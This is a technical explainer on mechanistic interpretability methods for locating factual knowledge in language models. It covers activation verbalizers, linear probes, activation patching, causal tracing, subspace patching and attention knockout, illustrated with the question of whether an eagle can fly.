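A verbalizer's answer can come from facts stored in its own weights rather than from the vector it reads. If the vector at "eagle" reveals only the word "eagle", the verbalizer can still answer "yes" when asked whether the animal can fly. A linear probe has only the knowledge it learns from its labels.

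### Can a verbalizer pass without activations?

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026, first released in September 2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* using six sets of attribute questions from earlier evaluations. The questions covered a country's currency, a dish's country, an athlete's sport, an athlete's position, the company behind a product and a star's constellation. As a baseline, they gave the verbalizer's underlying model the original text and the question, but no activations.

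With Llama-3.1-8B, the text-only baseline and LIT both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the baseline averaged 0.68, LIT 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT beat the baseline on some tasks, such as identifying athletes' sports with Llama (0.84 against 0.76). But the baseline did well enough overall that a high score on these tests can't establish whether a verbalizer read a fact from the activations or ignored them.

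Li and colleagues then showed that the shortcut is available in practice. They trained another model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, then had an ordinary model answer the questions from the reconstruction. This method averaged 0.64 over the six tasks, the same as LIT. The activations therefore contain enough of the text for a verbalizer to recover the subject's name and answer from its own knowledge. Later work calls this text inversion.

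A fairer test needs facts that only the target model was trained on. Li and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people with invented attributes, then took activations from questions about those people. Patchscopes and LIT both scored zero on all six attributes. In a follow-up with 200 people and up to ten values per attribute, they first trained the verbalizer on similar biographies, and it still scored zero. A linear probe reached 25%, compared with 10% for guessing, so the activations contained some of the information that the verbalizers failed to report.

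Another experiment used realistic names but shuffled the attributes, so that a name no longer hinted at the person's country or favourite food. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones the target model had learned. In an animal version, the target model would be trained on the claim that penguins can fly. A verbalizer that still answered "no" from the penguin's activation would probably be relying on its own knowledge.

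### Replies from work on activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues responded with their own version of the test, with 100 invented people whose attributes were shuffled. They trained the oracle only on activations from the original model, then applied it to a copy that had learned the biographies. Accuracy on the open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with the full training set, and it reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but text inversion can't explain the improvement, because the prompt contained only the person's name, which doesn't reveal the answer.

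The low scores may partly reflect how the target models had learned the facts. The models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but were near chance on yes/no versions. An oracle is unlikely to read a fact reliably if the target model can use it only when the question is worded in certain ways.

Holding the text constant gives a stronger reply. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) ran the same text through three copies of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. The verbalizer gave three different answers. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. The same design would suit questions about animals. One copy of a model would learn that velks fly, another would learn that they don't, and both would be asked the same question.

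These results show that verbalizers can read information that is absent from the text, but not that any particular answer came from such information. An oracle that reads a secret word correctly on one prompt may still answer the eagle question by recognising "eagle".

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, accept that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate. They built new training questions by splitting a model's written reasoning in two, giving the oracle activations from only the first part, and asking about the second. They designed the questions to be hard to answer from the text of the first part. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where chance is zero. The oracles still made up details, and after further training on narrow tasks they did not beat simple linear probes.

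Bauer and colleagues' advice on yes/no questions applies directly to questions about flight. Some oracles answered "no" by default, and on one task the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50, no better than chance. But when Bauer and colleagues measured how strongly it preferred "yes" to "no" on each item, the preference for "yes" was stronger for a true case than for a false one about 83% of the time, so the preferences contained information that the one-word answers did not show. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, similarly found that when the possible answers are known in advance, scoring each one directly gave the highest accuracy on all four oracles they tested.

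In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), one model turns the activation into text without seeing any question, and another answers from that text alone. For the eagle, this would at least make the shortcut visible, because if the text contains only "eagle", the information about flight came from the second model.

Free descriptions are harder to check. Natural language autoencoders train a verbalizer to describe an activation, rewarding it according to how well another model can reconstruct the activation from the description. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, examined four such systems released by Anthropic. A separate model could use the descriptions to classify the original text correctly 79% to 86% of the time, but 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported or contradicted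 by the text. For example, when describing a passage about a man named Di'Jonn Grizzell, a verbalizer invented several other names.

However, Lek and colleagues checked claims against the text, not against the model's knowledge. If a description of the activation at "eagle" mentioned flight, their method might count the claim as unsupported even if the model had added that information to the activation. Their figures are good evidence that readers shouldn't accept each sentence of a description without checking it, but they don't measure the share of claims that misdescribe the activation.

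### What a probe's accuracy supports

Suppose a linear probe on the layer 15 vector at the animal's name, such as "eagle", correctly labels 11 of the 12 exceptions, none of which it saw during fitting. The researcher can conclude that a single weighted sum of the vector's entries can recover whether the animal flies, but not where that information came from. The weights of earlier layers may have supplied it as a stored fact, or the probe may have combined separate signs, such as wings and body size, into a prediction that the model never makes. A probe would also score well if each prompt began by stating which animals can fly. The accuracy would be the same even if no later component used the vector, so the researcher has to change the vector to find out whether the model's answer depends on it.

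## Copying internal states from one prompt to another

Activation patching replaces a vector with one that the model computed while reading about a different animal. This avoids a problem with setting the vector to zero. The model may never compute a zero vector in ordinary use, so a wrong answer after that change could just mean that the researcher disrupted the model's processing.

### The procedure and the recovery score

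The two prompts should differ only in the animal, so the plural template "Question: can eagles fly? Answer:" is a good choice. If "eagles" and "penguins" are one token each, both prompts have eight tokens. The experiment then takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the eagle prompt and save its activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it on the penguin prompt and record the answer. Researchers call this the corrupt run, although nothing is wrong with the prompt.
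3. Run it on the penguin prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the eagle prompt, such as the residual stream at the animal's name after layer 15. The model computes everything downstream from the new value.

The researcher measures each answer by its logit difference and then calculates the recovery score R, the share of the difference between the first two runs that the patch restores:

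LD = logit(yes) − logit(no)

R = (LD_patched − LD_corrupt) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupt)

Suppose LD is +4 for the eagle, −3 for the penguin and +2 for the patched penguin. Then R = (2 + 3) / (4 + 3) = 5/7, or 0.71. A score of 0 means the patch did not change LD, and a score of 1 means it raised LD to the eagle's value. Scores below 0 or above 1 are possible.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend this score over one based on probabilities. A component that adds 2 to LD does so almost regardless of what other components add. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that the same increase can raise the answer's probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on how probable the answer already was.

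The logit difference also has a weakness: a patch that wrecks the model can look like a partial success. If the patched model no longer prefers either answer, LD moves from −3 to 0, and R is 3/7, or about 0.43. The researcher can detect this by checking the two logits separately, since a real recovery should raise the logit for "yes" as well as lower the one for "no".

Researchers usually start with the residual stream and patch every layer and position in turn. With 32 layers and eight tokens, that makes 256 patched runs. Some values of R are known in advance. R is 0 at the three tokens before the animal's name, because their vectors are identical in both prompts. It is 1 if the researcher copies the animal's input vector before the first layer, since that amounts to changing the word. It is also 1 at the answer position after the last layer, because the vector there determines the model's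 prediction. The results are informative only about what happens between these points. To locate the information more precisely, the researcher can then patch the output of a single attention head or MLP layer.

A patch can reveal only components whose output differs between the two animals. Patching between the eagle and the penguin would miss the components that detect a yes/no question and those that detect that the animal is a bird. Patching between an eagle and a dog would reveal the bird components.

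### Causal tracing

The founding experiment on facts, reported by Meng, Bau and colleagues in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), used noise instead of another subject. They studied GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights. They first ran the model normally on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with random noise added to the input vectors of the subject's tokens, so that the input no longer identified the landmark. The noise had a standard deviation three times that of the model's token vectors. Finally, they repeated the noisy run while restoring selected activations to their clean values. They called this method causal tracing.

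In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. Most facts start from a much lower level. Over the 1,000 statements that Meng and colleagues used, all of which GPT-2 XL completed correctly, the right word had an average probability of about 27%, and noise lowered it to about 8.5%. They call the difference, which they give as 18.6 percentage points, the total effect. The rise in probability when they restore an activation is its indirect effect. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the equivalent of R for probabilities:

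| Restored at the last subject position | Indirect effect (points) | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at layer 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| Outputs of ten neighbouring MLP layers | 6.6 | 35% |
| Outputs of ten neighbouring attention layers | 1.6 | 9% |

Late layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the prediction comes from there. The strong effect in the middle layers at the last subject position was a new discovery. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that the middle MLP layers at that position retrieve what the model has memorised about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

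The figure of 6.6 comes from restoring ten MLP layers together. Restoring a single MLP output generally had a negligible effect. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment with windows of three, five and ten layers and compared each result with the sum of the effects of restoring the same layers one at a time. The peak effects with windows were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the peaks of the summed effects, respectively. They suggest that restoring a window may block noisy information from re-entering between the restored layers, or that the layers may jointly do something that none of them does alone. In a plot made with ten-layer windows, a peak at layer 17 shows the effect of restoring layers 13 to 22 together.

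Some prompts also differ from the average. When the model recalled where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the token "Mitsubishi" mattered most, and the last token, "Electric", had little effect. "Flying fox" may be similar, because its first word distinguishes the animal from a fox.

Researchers still use the method to choose which layers to edit. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces it on Gemma-2-2B, again with noise and windows of ten layers, and selects layers 3 to 10. In those layers, holding the MLP outputs at their noisy values made the most difference relative to holding the attention outputs at theirs.

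### Noise or another animal

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether the pattern in GPT-2 XL depends on the noise. They assembled 145 pairs of prompts with interchangeable subjects, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, from the same source as the original statements. They then restored a window of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject position. They found a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it no longer stood out when they swapped the subject instead, whether they measured probability or the logit difference. Across different window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swapped subject.

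GPT-2 XL answered only 49% of these prompts correctly, so many of the pairs contained no stored fact to trace. That would weaken any peak, but both methods used the same pairs, so the low accuracy can't explain the gap between the methods' results.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the fact, because such inputs did not appear in its training. Their evidence comes from another task, in which GPT-2 small, a smaller model of the same family, reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and must supply "Mary". A few attention heads copy the right name to the end of the prompt. On ordinary prompts, those heads gave that name an average attention share of 0.58. When the researchers changed the second "John" to "Mary", the heads attended to "John" in the same way. When they added noise to the second "John" instead, the heads split their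 attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the earlier heads that influence these heads recovered the whole logit difference after the swap (1.04) but only about half of it after the noise (0.49).

The evidence is suggestive, but Zhang and Nanda call it tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. Noise also doesn't always produce the sharper peak, since swapping did so on some arithmetic tasks in the larger model GPT-J.

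Noise also removes more information than a swap does. The model might no longer represent a noisy "eagles" as an animal at all, so restoring any component that contributes "this is a bird" would push the output towards "yes". If "penguins" replaces "eagles" instead, both runs contain that information, and restoring it has no effect. The swap is therefore a narrower test, and a more relevant one for finding what the model stores about eagles in particular. If a few middle MLP layers held such facts, restoring those layers should still produce a peak under the swap. The peak is weak in GPT-2 XL, which is evidence against a sharp concentration in those layers but doesn't rule out some role for them.

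Yes/no questions have a further problem with noise. Suppose the model mildly prefers "no", with an LD of −1, when it can't tell which animal the question is about. Noise then moves the eagle from +4 to −1, a difference of 5 that a patch can restore, but it moves the penguin only from −3 to −1, a difference of 2. Because of this default answer, the experiment would trace the eagle's ability to fly much more easily than the penguin's inability.

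The choice of measure can also change which token appears to store the information. When Zhang and Nanda swapped subjects and measured probability, the effects at the last subject token added up to 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens. With the logit difference, the ratio was 1.22. When they used noise instead of swapping subjects, the ratio was 1.74 with probability and 0.77 with the logit difference, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect under the second measure.

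### Restoring and removing

So far, every patch has copied a clean activation into a corrupt run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. The researcher can also copy the penguin's activation into the eagle run to test whether the original activation is necessary for the model to keep answering "yes". The two experiments can disagree completely, so neither result can be inferred from the other.

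Suppose the model stores the information that eagles fly in two places, A and B, and answers "yes" if it finds that information in either one. Copying the state at either place from the eagle run into the penguin run is then enough to produce a "yes". Removing the information from only one place in the eagle run doesn't change the answer, because the other copy remains, but removing it from both does. A researcher who tried only single removals would conclude that neither place matters.

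*How to use and interpret activation patching* describes this as an OR gate and contrasts it with an AND gate, in which the model needs both places. An invented example of an AND gate would be a model that infers flight from "has wings" at A together with "is light enough" at B:

| | Restore one place in the penguin run | Remove one place from the eagle run |
|---|---|---|
| Either copy is enough (OR) | Answer becomes "yes" | Answer stays "yes" |
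| Both parts are needed (AND) | Answer stays "no" | Answer becomes "no" |

The gate the researcher finds depends on which animal's prompt is the clean one. If either copy is enough for "yes", then "no" requires both copies to indicate that the animal can't fly. The same model would therefore have looked like an AND gate if the researcher had used the penguin prompt as the clean one. Copying states in both directions for each pair of animals avoids this mistake.

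Real models contain something close to an OR gate. In the task with John and Mary, switching off the heads that copy the name causes backup heads, which otherwise do little, to take over. These backups tend to replace only part of the lost effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites work in which they compensated for about 70% of the loss, so removing a component that contributed 2 to the logit difference would have lowered it by only 0.6. The component's effect can still be detected, but the component looks much less important than it normally is. If removing one layer has almost no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that the layer plays no part in recalling whether an animal can fly.

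Researchers can also restrict a patch to a single connection. This method, called path patching, sends the new value to one chosen later component, while the rest continue to receive the old value. It can show whether an MLP layer influences the answer only through a later attention head, or directly while the head adjusts the strength of the signal. An ordinary patch sends the new value to every later component, so these two cases look the same.

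### Changing flight and nothing else

Copying the whole vector from "eagles" to "penguins" changes more than the model's answer about flight. Copying only the part that represents flight should make the model answer that penguins can fly, without changing its answers about their other attributes.

Subspace patching changes the vector only along selected directions. For a single direction v of length one, the patched vector is

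h_patched = h_penguin + (v·h_eagle − v·h_penguin) v

The patch replaces the penguin prompt's value along the direction v with the eagle prompt's value and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. Researchers often use distributed alignment search (DAS) to find a suitable v. DAS starts from a random direction, patches along it for many pairs of prompts, and adjusts the direction by gradient descent until the patched model gives the intended answers.

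*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this purpose. It covers five types of subject: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The 563 physical objects are closest to the animal question. Their attributes include biological category, colour, size and texture, but not flight. In the standard example, the researcher copies the continent part of the model's activations from a sentence about Tokyo into its processing of "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change to "Asia", but with the same patch, the model should still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French".

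The benchmark scores these two requirements separately and then averages them:

Cause = share of questions about the target attribute whose answer changes to the other subject's value

Iso = share of questions about the other attributes whose answer stays the same

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

If a flight patch made the model call penguins fliers in 80% of tests (Cause) and left 90% of its other answers about penguins unchanged (Iso), its Disentangle score would be the average, 0.85. Copying the whole vector might raise Cause to 1, but Iso would be near 0, for a score of about 0.5. Doing nothing also scores about 0.5, with Cause near 0 and Iso near 1, so a score is meaningful only if it is well above 0.5.

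Huang and colleagues check that a direction generalises by fitting it on some subjects or templates and testing it on others. Their best method on Llama2-7B was a version of DAS trained on both requirements at once. They caution that a perfect score may be unattainable, because a model may not represent two attributes separately. Flight and having wings could be such a pair, in which case failing to separate them would be a finding about the model.

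Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of mechanistic interpretability methods, ran several of them on the city questions with two newer models. Half of the test questions asked about the attribute that the patch was meant to change, and half about a different one. The table gives the percentage of correct outcomes at each method's best layer:

| Method | Gemma-2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama-3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
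|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 84 | 67 | 70 | 77 | 61 | 66 |
| Selected single numbers of the vector | 65 | 64 | 57 | 69 | 61 | 59 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 70 | 56 | 56 | 73 | 55 | 53 |
| Whole vector | 64 | 57 | 56 | 61 | 53 | 58 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It was a popular candidate for finding a model's natural units. On these questions, its features did better than single numbers from the activation vector only for continents, and Mueller and colleagues conclude from all their tasks that the features are no better than those numbers as units of analysis. Averaged over layers, DAS scored highest on every attribute. At the best layer, it scored one point lower on continents in Llama than a variant that selects among principal components, the directions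 along which the activations vary most.

DAS did best, which Mueller and colleagues acknowledge is unsurprising because it alone learns its directions from examples of the desired result. It is more striking that DAS still scored far below 100. The country results were the lowest for both models, perhaps because a country determines its continent. The test requires the model to place Paris in Japan while keeping it in Europe, which is like making a penguin fly without changing its wings or weight.

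### The subspace illusion

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how a method that searches for any direction producing the right answer can find one that the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and its value is (3, 0) for the eagle and (−3, 0) for the penguin. The first number differs between the animals but is causally disconnected, because no later component uses it. The second is dormant. It is 0 for both animals, but if it changed, later components would respond by adding 2 to the logit difference for each unit. Neither number affects the answer, so the model's information about flight must come from somewhere else.

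Now take the direction halfway between the two numbers, v = (1, 1)/√2. The eagle's value along v is 3/√2 and the penguin's is −3/√2. By the formula for subspace patching, the patch adds (6/√2)·v = (3, 3) to the penguin's vector:

(−3, 0) + (3, 3) = (0, 3)

The dormant second number is now 3, which raises LD from −3 to +3. R is 6/7, or 0.86, even though the component contributed nothing to either answer. The patch linked the disconnected number, which differs between the animals, to the dormant number, which can change the answer. The model has no such link without the patch.

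Makelov and colleagues argue that such pairs are common in the hidden activations of MLP layers, the values that determine how strongly each neuron contributes. If a layer has 4,000 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 1,000 numbers, at least 3,000 independent directions in the hidden activations have no effect on its output. Activations along some of these directions are likely to differ between eagles and penguins. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the task with John and Mary and found a direction of this kind in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributes very little. They found the same problem in factual recall, where they also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the weights.

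Subspace patching can still be valid despite the illusion. In the same task, Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find a direction in the residual stream and confirmed its role with further experiments. They consider the residual stream less prone to the problem, and the *MIB* results on cities come from there. However, the two *RAVEL* scores can't rule out the illusion, because a direction that activated a dormant pathway to "can fly" and affected nothing else would score well on both.

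One counterargument is that whether the effect counts as an "illusion" depends on how one divides up the activation. The two numbers in the example could instead be described by their components along the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both components differ between the animals and influence the answer, but their influences cancel out. On this description, the patch changed a real representation of flight without changing the opposing one, so the two no longer cancelled. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, so a single patch can't settle which is better. Makelov and colleagues accept that cancelling representations are possible, but they find it implausible that a model would have them in practically every MLP layer between two components that exchange a feature. This judgement about how models are likely to work seems reasonable, but it isn't a proof.

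For most purposes the dispute matters less than it seems, because even on the charitable description the component has no net effect on whether the model says that eagles fly. A researcher can check this by copying the whole vector, which in the example gives (3, 0) and leaves LD at −3 and R at 0. If patching part of a vector works far better than patching all of it, the result is suspect. Another test is to drop the disconnected part of v and patch along the rest. In the example, the rest is the second number, which is 0 for both animals, so the effect disappears.

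### A high score and the place of storage

Even when a patch has none of these faults, a high R doesn't establish where the model stores the fact. For example, replacing the vector for "penguins" with the one for "eagles" before the first layer gives R = 1, but that vector may only identify the word. All the knowledge about eagles could come from later layers, which compute their output from whatever vector the researcher inserts.

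The opposite problem arises in later layers. A vector from layer 20 contains the results of the first 19 layers at that position, so restoring it restores everything they contributed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* warns that such a patch can succeed without changing an important earlier component. R should be high at any point through which all the relevant information passes. This is why patching the dog's name supplied by a prompt could restore the whole answer, even though the weights stored nothing about that dog.

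Two hypothetical models store whether an animal can fly in different places. One has this information in the table of input vectors, and the other adds it in the MLP of layer 5. In both, attention at layer 20 copies it from the animal's name to the answer position. If a researcher patches the residual stream at the animal's name, R is 1 from the input up to layer 19 in both models, so the two maps are identical.

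To locate the source of the information more precisely, Meng and colleagues combined two interventions. They restored the clean vector at a subject token in one layer, but held the MLP outputs at that token at their values from the noisy run. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring higher layers helped almost as much as before. Holding the attention outputs instead did not produce this difference between lower and higher layers. The effect of restoring a low layer therefore depends on the middle MLP layers, which an ordinary patch could not have shown. This fits the hypothesis that the middle MLP layers supply the fact.

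Sun and colleagues' objection to activation experiments still applies to this result, because the middle MLP layers might only be amplifying information about flight that came from the input table.

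## The route from the animal's name to the answer

To find out how a fact gets from the last subject position to the answer position, Geva and colleagues followed the information between the two and described a route in three steps:

1. Early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at the last subject position.
2. The answer position receives information about which attribute the prompt asks for. The literature calls this the relation.
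3. Attention heads at the answer position extract that one attribute from the subject's vector.

In the eagle prompt, the vector at "eagle" would come to represent flight, feathers and hunting, regardless of the question. The answer position would get the question's topic from "fly", and an attention head would then pick out the eagle's ability to fly.

### Blocking attention

Geva and colleagues studied GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". Their exact figures are now dated, but later researchers have found the same order of steps in newer models.

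"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" uses a technique called attention knockout to find in which layers the answer position reads the subject. It blocks this reading by setting a head's comparison score for the subject's positions to minus infinity. Those positions then get no attention, and the other shares grow to add up to one. Because the information could also pass through a neighbouring layer, the paper blocks all heads in nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

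Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the prompt's other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the effect in earlier layers. The answer position therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

The knockout tests only the direct link between two positions. Information can still reach the answer position indirectly if "fly" has already read the eagle's vector and the answer position then reads "fly". Geva and colleagues acknowledge this leakage, which may be one reason the probability did not fall further.

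### What the subject's vector contains

To see what the model had added at the subject's last token, Geva and colleagues scored the words in the model's vocabulary against the vector there, a step the model itself performs only after its last layer. For "Iron Man", the highest-scoring words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". They then measured what share of the top 50 words for each subject appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it, ignoring common words. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50%, compared with 4% when they used the average of the input vectors of the name's tokens.

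They then set the outputs of ten consecutive layers to zero at that position. Zeroing early MLP outputs cut the share of related words by about 88%, while zeroing attention outputs cut it by less than 30%. This is their main evidence that early MLP layers supply the attributes.

Related words are only a rough substitute for attributes, though. The top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The measure would be especially weak for flight, because texts about penguins mention flying too. If the vector for a penguin promoted "fly", it would score well whether the model had stored that penguins can fly or that they can't.

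For the last step, Geva and colleagues looked at what each attention layer adds at the answer position. For 68% of the prompts, at least one attention layer's output had the model's eventual answer as its top word, compared with 31% for MLP layers. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the 68% to 30%. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the attention heads did more than copy that vector's most prominent word.

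Some heads may store facts themselves. In 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head that ranked the attribute among its top ten words when they applied its weights to the input vector of one of the name's tokens. A head like this could turn a vector that only identifies the eagle into one that represents flight. The analysis is approximate, because in a real run the head receives a vector that earlier layers have changed.

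In all these prompts, the next word should be the attribute itself, so a head that extracts "Apple" for Beats Music has produced the answer. When the question is whether an eagle can fly, the answer is "yes", and a head that extracts "fly" has not yet produced it. The three-step account leaves out whatever turns the attribute into a yes or a no.

### The athletes, and a lookup nobody could explain

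A Google DeepMind team examined the same route more closely for one attribute, the sport an athlete plays. They tested Pythia 2.8B, a 32-layer model from 2023, on 1,500 athletes across three sports, and worked backwards from the answer. They replaced each attention head's and MLP layer's output at the answer position with its output for an athlete who plays another sport, but only along the direct connection to the final prediction. A few heads accounted for most of the effect, and they mostly attended to the last token of the athlete's name.

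One head in layer 16 was especially important. The team built a probe without training by combining this head's weights with the stored vectors for "baseball", "basketball" and "football". The probe identified the sport of 98% of the athletes from the vector at the last token of each name. Unlike a trained probe, it reads the vector in the same way as a head that the model demonstrably uses.

When the same probe was applied to earlier layers, it reached about 90% accuracy by layer 6. It worked nearly as well when the input contained only the athlete's name, with no question or worked example. The model therefore looks up the sport whether or not the prompt includes a question about it, as the first of the three steps implies.

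The team could also remove most of the attention layers without much loss. In their simplified version of the model, attention in layers 0 and 1 gathers the parts of the name at its last token, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the name into a representation of the athlete. This version identified the correct sport for 85% of athletes, and up to 94% with more MLP layers, compared with about a third for guessing. Ending the lookup at layer 6 is partly a convention, because accuracy rose so gradually that the team could have chosen almost any layer from 4 to 15.

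Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) could not explain how the MLP layers look up facts about a person from the name. *Fact Finding*, the overview of their project, describes two hypotheses that failed in their strong forms. According to one, certain neurons respond only when the first name is "Michael" and the surname is "Jordan", and directly output everything the model knows about him. The same neurons should then matter for every fact about Jordan, but when the team replaced neurons' activations one at a time, the effects on different facts were barely correlated. The team also found that the MLP layers depend on one another's outputs, which would not be necessary if the lookup happened in a single step.

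The other hypothesis was that the first few layers scramble the name into a code and later layers look up the code. Scrambling would be useful because a "Michael Duncan" shouldn't be classed as a basketball player just because Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan are. If the early layers only scrambled the name, a probe on them should do no better than chance, but its accuracy improved throughout those layers. Nanda and colleagues still think the hypothesis may be partly true, because the layers do break the simple relationship between a full name and its parts.

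They recommend treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors it produces. In a later comment, Nanda called the results "fairly negative" and took them as a reason to be less ambitious about reverse-engineering whole models. The project still narrowed the lookup down to a few layers, which is useful even without an explanation of the weights.

The athlete result may not carry over fully to animals. The study used people because one part of a name rarely identifies anyone, so the model has to combine several tokens before it can retrieve facts about the person. The word "eagle" may be a single token, and training could have put some information about flight directly into its input vector.

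The gathering of tokens also matters for a finding that seems to contradict the first step. Choe, Cho and colleagues ran causal tracing on 17 models, using 100 facts for each, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject position had a strong effect. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek model built on it, restoring early attention outputs had the stronger effect. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen-based models store facts more in early attention than in MLP layers.

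Their experiments did not all agree. Holding the early attention outputs at their noisy values hardly reduced the effect in the Qwen-based models. Choe and colleagues attributed this to the method's failure to suppress attention enough, and when they set the outputs to zero instead, the results again pointed to attention. But early attention may matter because it brings the rest of the name to the last subject position. Without it, the MLP layers would receive only part of the name, even if they stored every fact. The results show that a researcher can't assume MLP outputs will dominate the early layers of every model.

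### Contributions that add up

Geva and colleagues describe the last step as selective: the answer position uses the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a cruder process in Pythia-2.8b. They wrote 106 prompts across ten relations, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". For each attention head, they calculated how much it adds directly to the logit of the right answer, and then divided that amount according to which tokens the head had read. They found four kinds of contribution:

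- Subject heads read the subject and promote its attributes, often regardless of the question. One still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from.
- Relation heads read words such as "country" and promote many possible answers, with little regard to the subject.
- Mixed heads read both.
- MLP layers at the answer position promote many possible answers, much as relation heads do.

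The right answer scores highest because both the subject heads and the relation heads add to its score. In an invented example, the subject heads add 2 each to "Italy", "Rome" and "ancient", and the relation heads add 2 each to "Italy", "Spain" and "France". "Italy" ends up with 4 and every other word with 2, although neither group of heads added more to "Italy" than to the other words it raised.

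Subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, not counting components that pushed against that answer. How much each component mattered depended on the question. Removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the model's loss, which is higher when the right answer is less probable, by 17% for questions about athletes' sports and by 250% for questions about which country a landmark is in. For the MLP layers, the increases were 483% and 207%, respectively.

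Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads that attended to the subject more strongly when the prompt asked for a matching attribute, and all of them concerned countries. Their disagreement with Geva and colleagues may come partly from how each group measured extraction. Geva and colleagues measured the summed output of all heads in a layer, so a subject head and a relation head in the same layer could together look like one selective extraction.

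Chughtai and colleagues classify a head as a subject head if it gets at least ten times as much of the answer from the subject as from the relation, but they acknowledge that this boundary is somewhat arbitrary. The distinction was also less clear in the larger Pythia-6.9b, where one head attended only to the word "sport" but still promoted basketball for Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked the relation's words from attending to the athlete's name, the head no longer favoured the right sport. Information about the athlete's sport had evidently moved to the word "sport" first. In a larger model, "fly" could likewise come to carry information about the eagle's ability to fly.

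Yes/no questions pose a problem for simple addition. "Basketball" and "USA" are different words, so a head that promotes the wrong attribute does little harm. But suppose that, whatever the prompt asked, one head added "yes" because penguins can swim and another added "no" because they can't fly. The two heads would conflict on both questions. The model presumably has to use the word "fly" to select the attribute before it produces a yes or a no. Chughtai and colleagues did not study such questions, so it is unknown how much of their account applies here.

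### From the subject to the answer position

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, used activation patching to test whether newer models follow the order that Geva and colleagues observed. The tests covered four models with roughly three to eight billion weights and eight kinds of prompt, including capitals, languages, plurals and chemical symbols.

In one experiment, Agarwal copied the vector at the answer position from one prompt to another. If the original prompt asks for the capital of France and the copied vector comes from a prompt about the language of France, the answer "French" shows that the vector carried the relation. If the copied vector comes from a prompt about the capital of Japan, the answer "Tokyo" shows that it carried the information specific to the subject. The table gives the first tested layer at which each kind of transfer succeeded more than 40% of the time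 and continued to do so at the next tested layer:

| Model | Number of layers | Relation transfers from layer | Subject transfers from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 |

The relation came first in all four models, and it still did when Agarwal set the threshold at 20%, 30% or 50%. The size of the gap is less certain, since in Llama-3.2-3B it shrank from 12 layers to 4 when the threshold rose from 40% to 50%.

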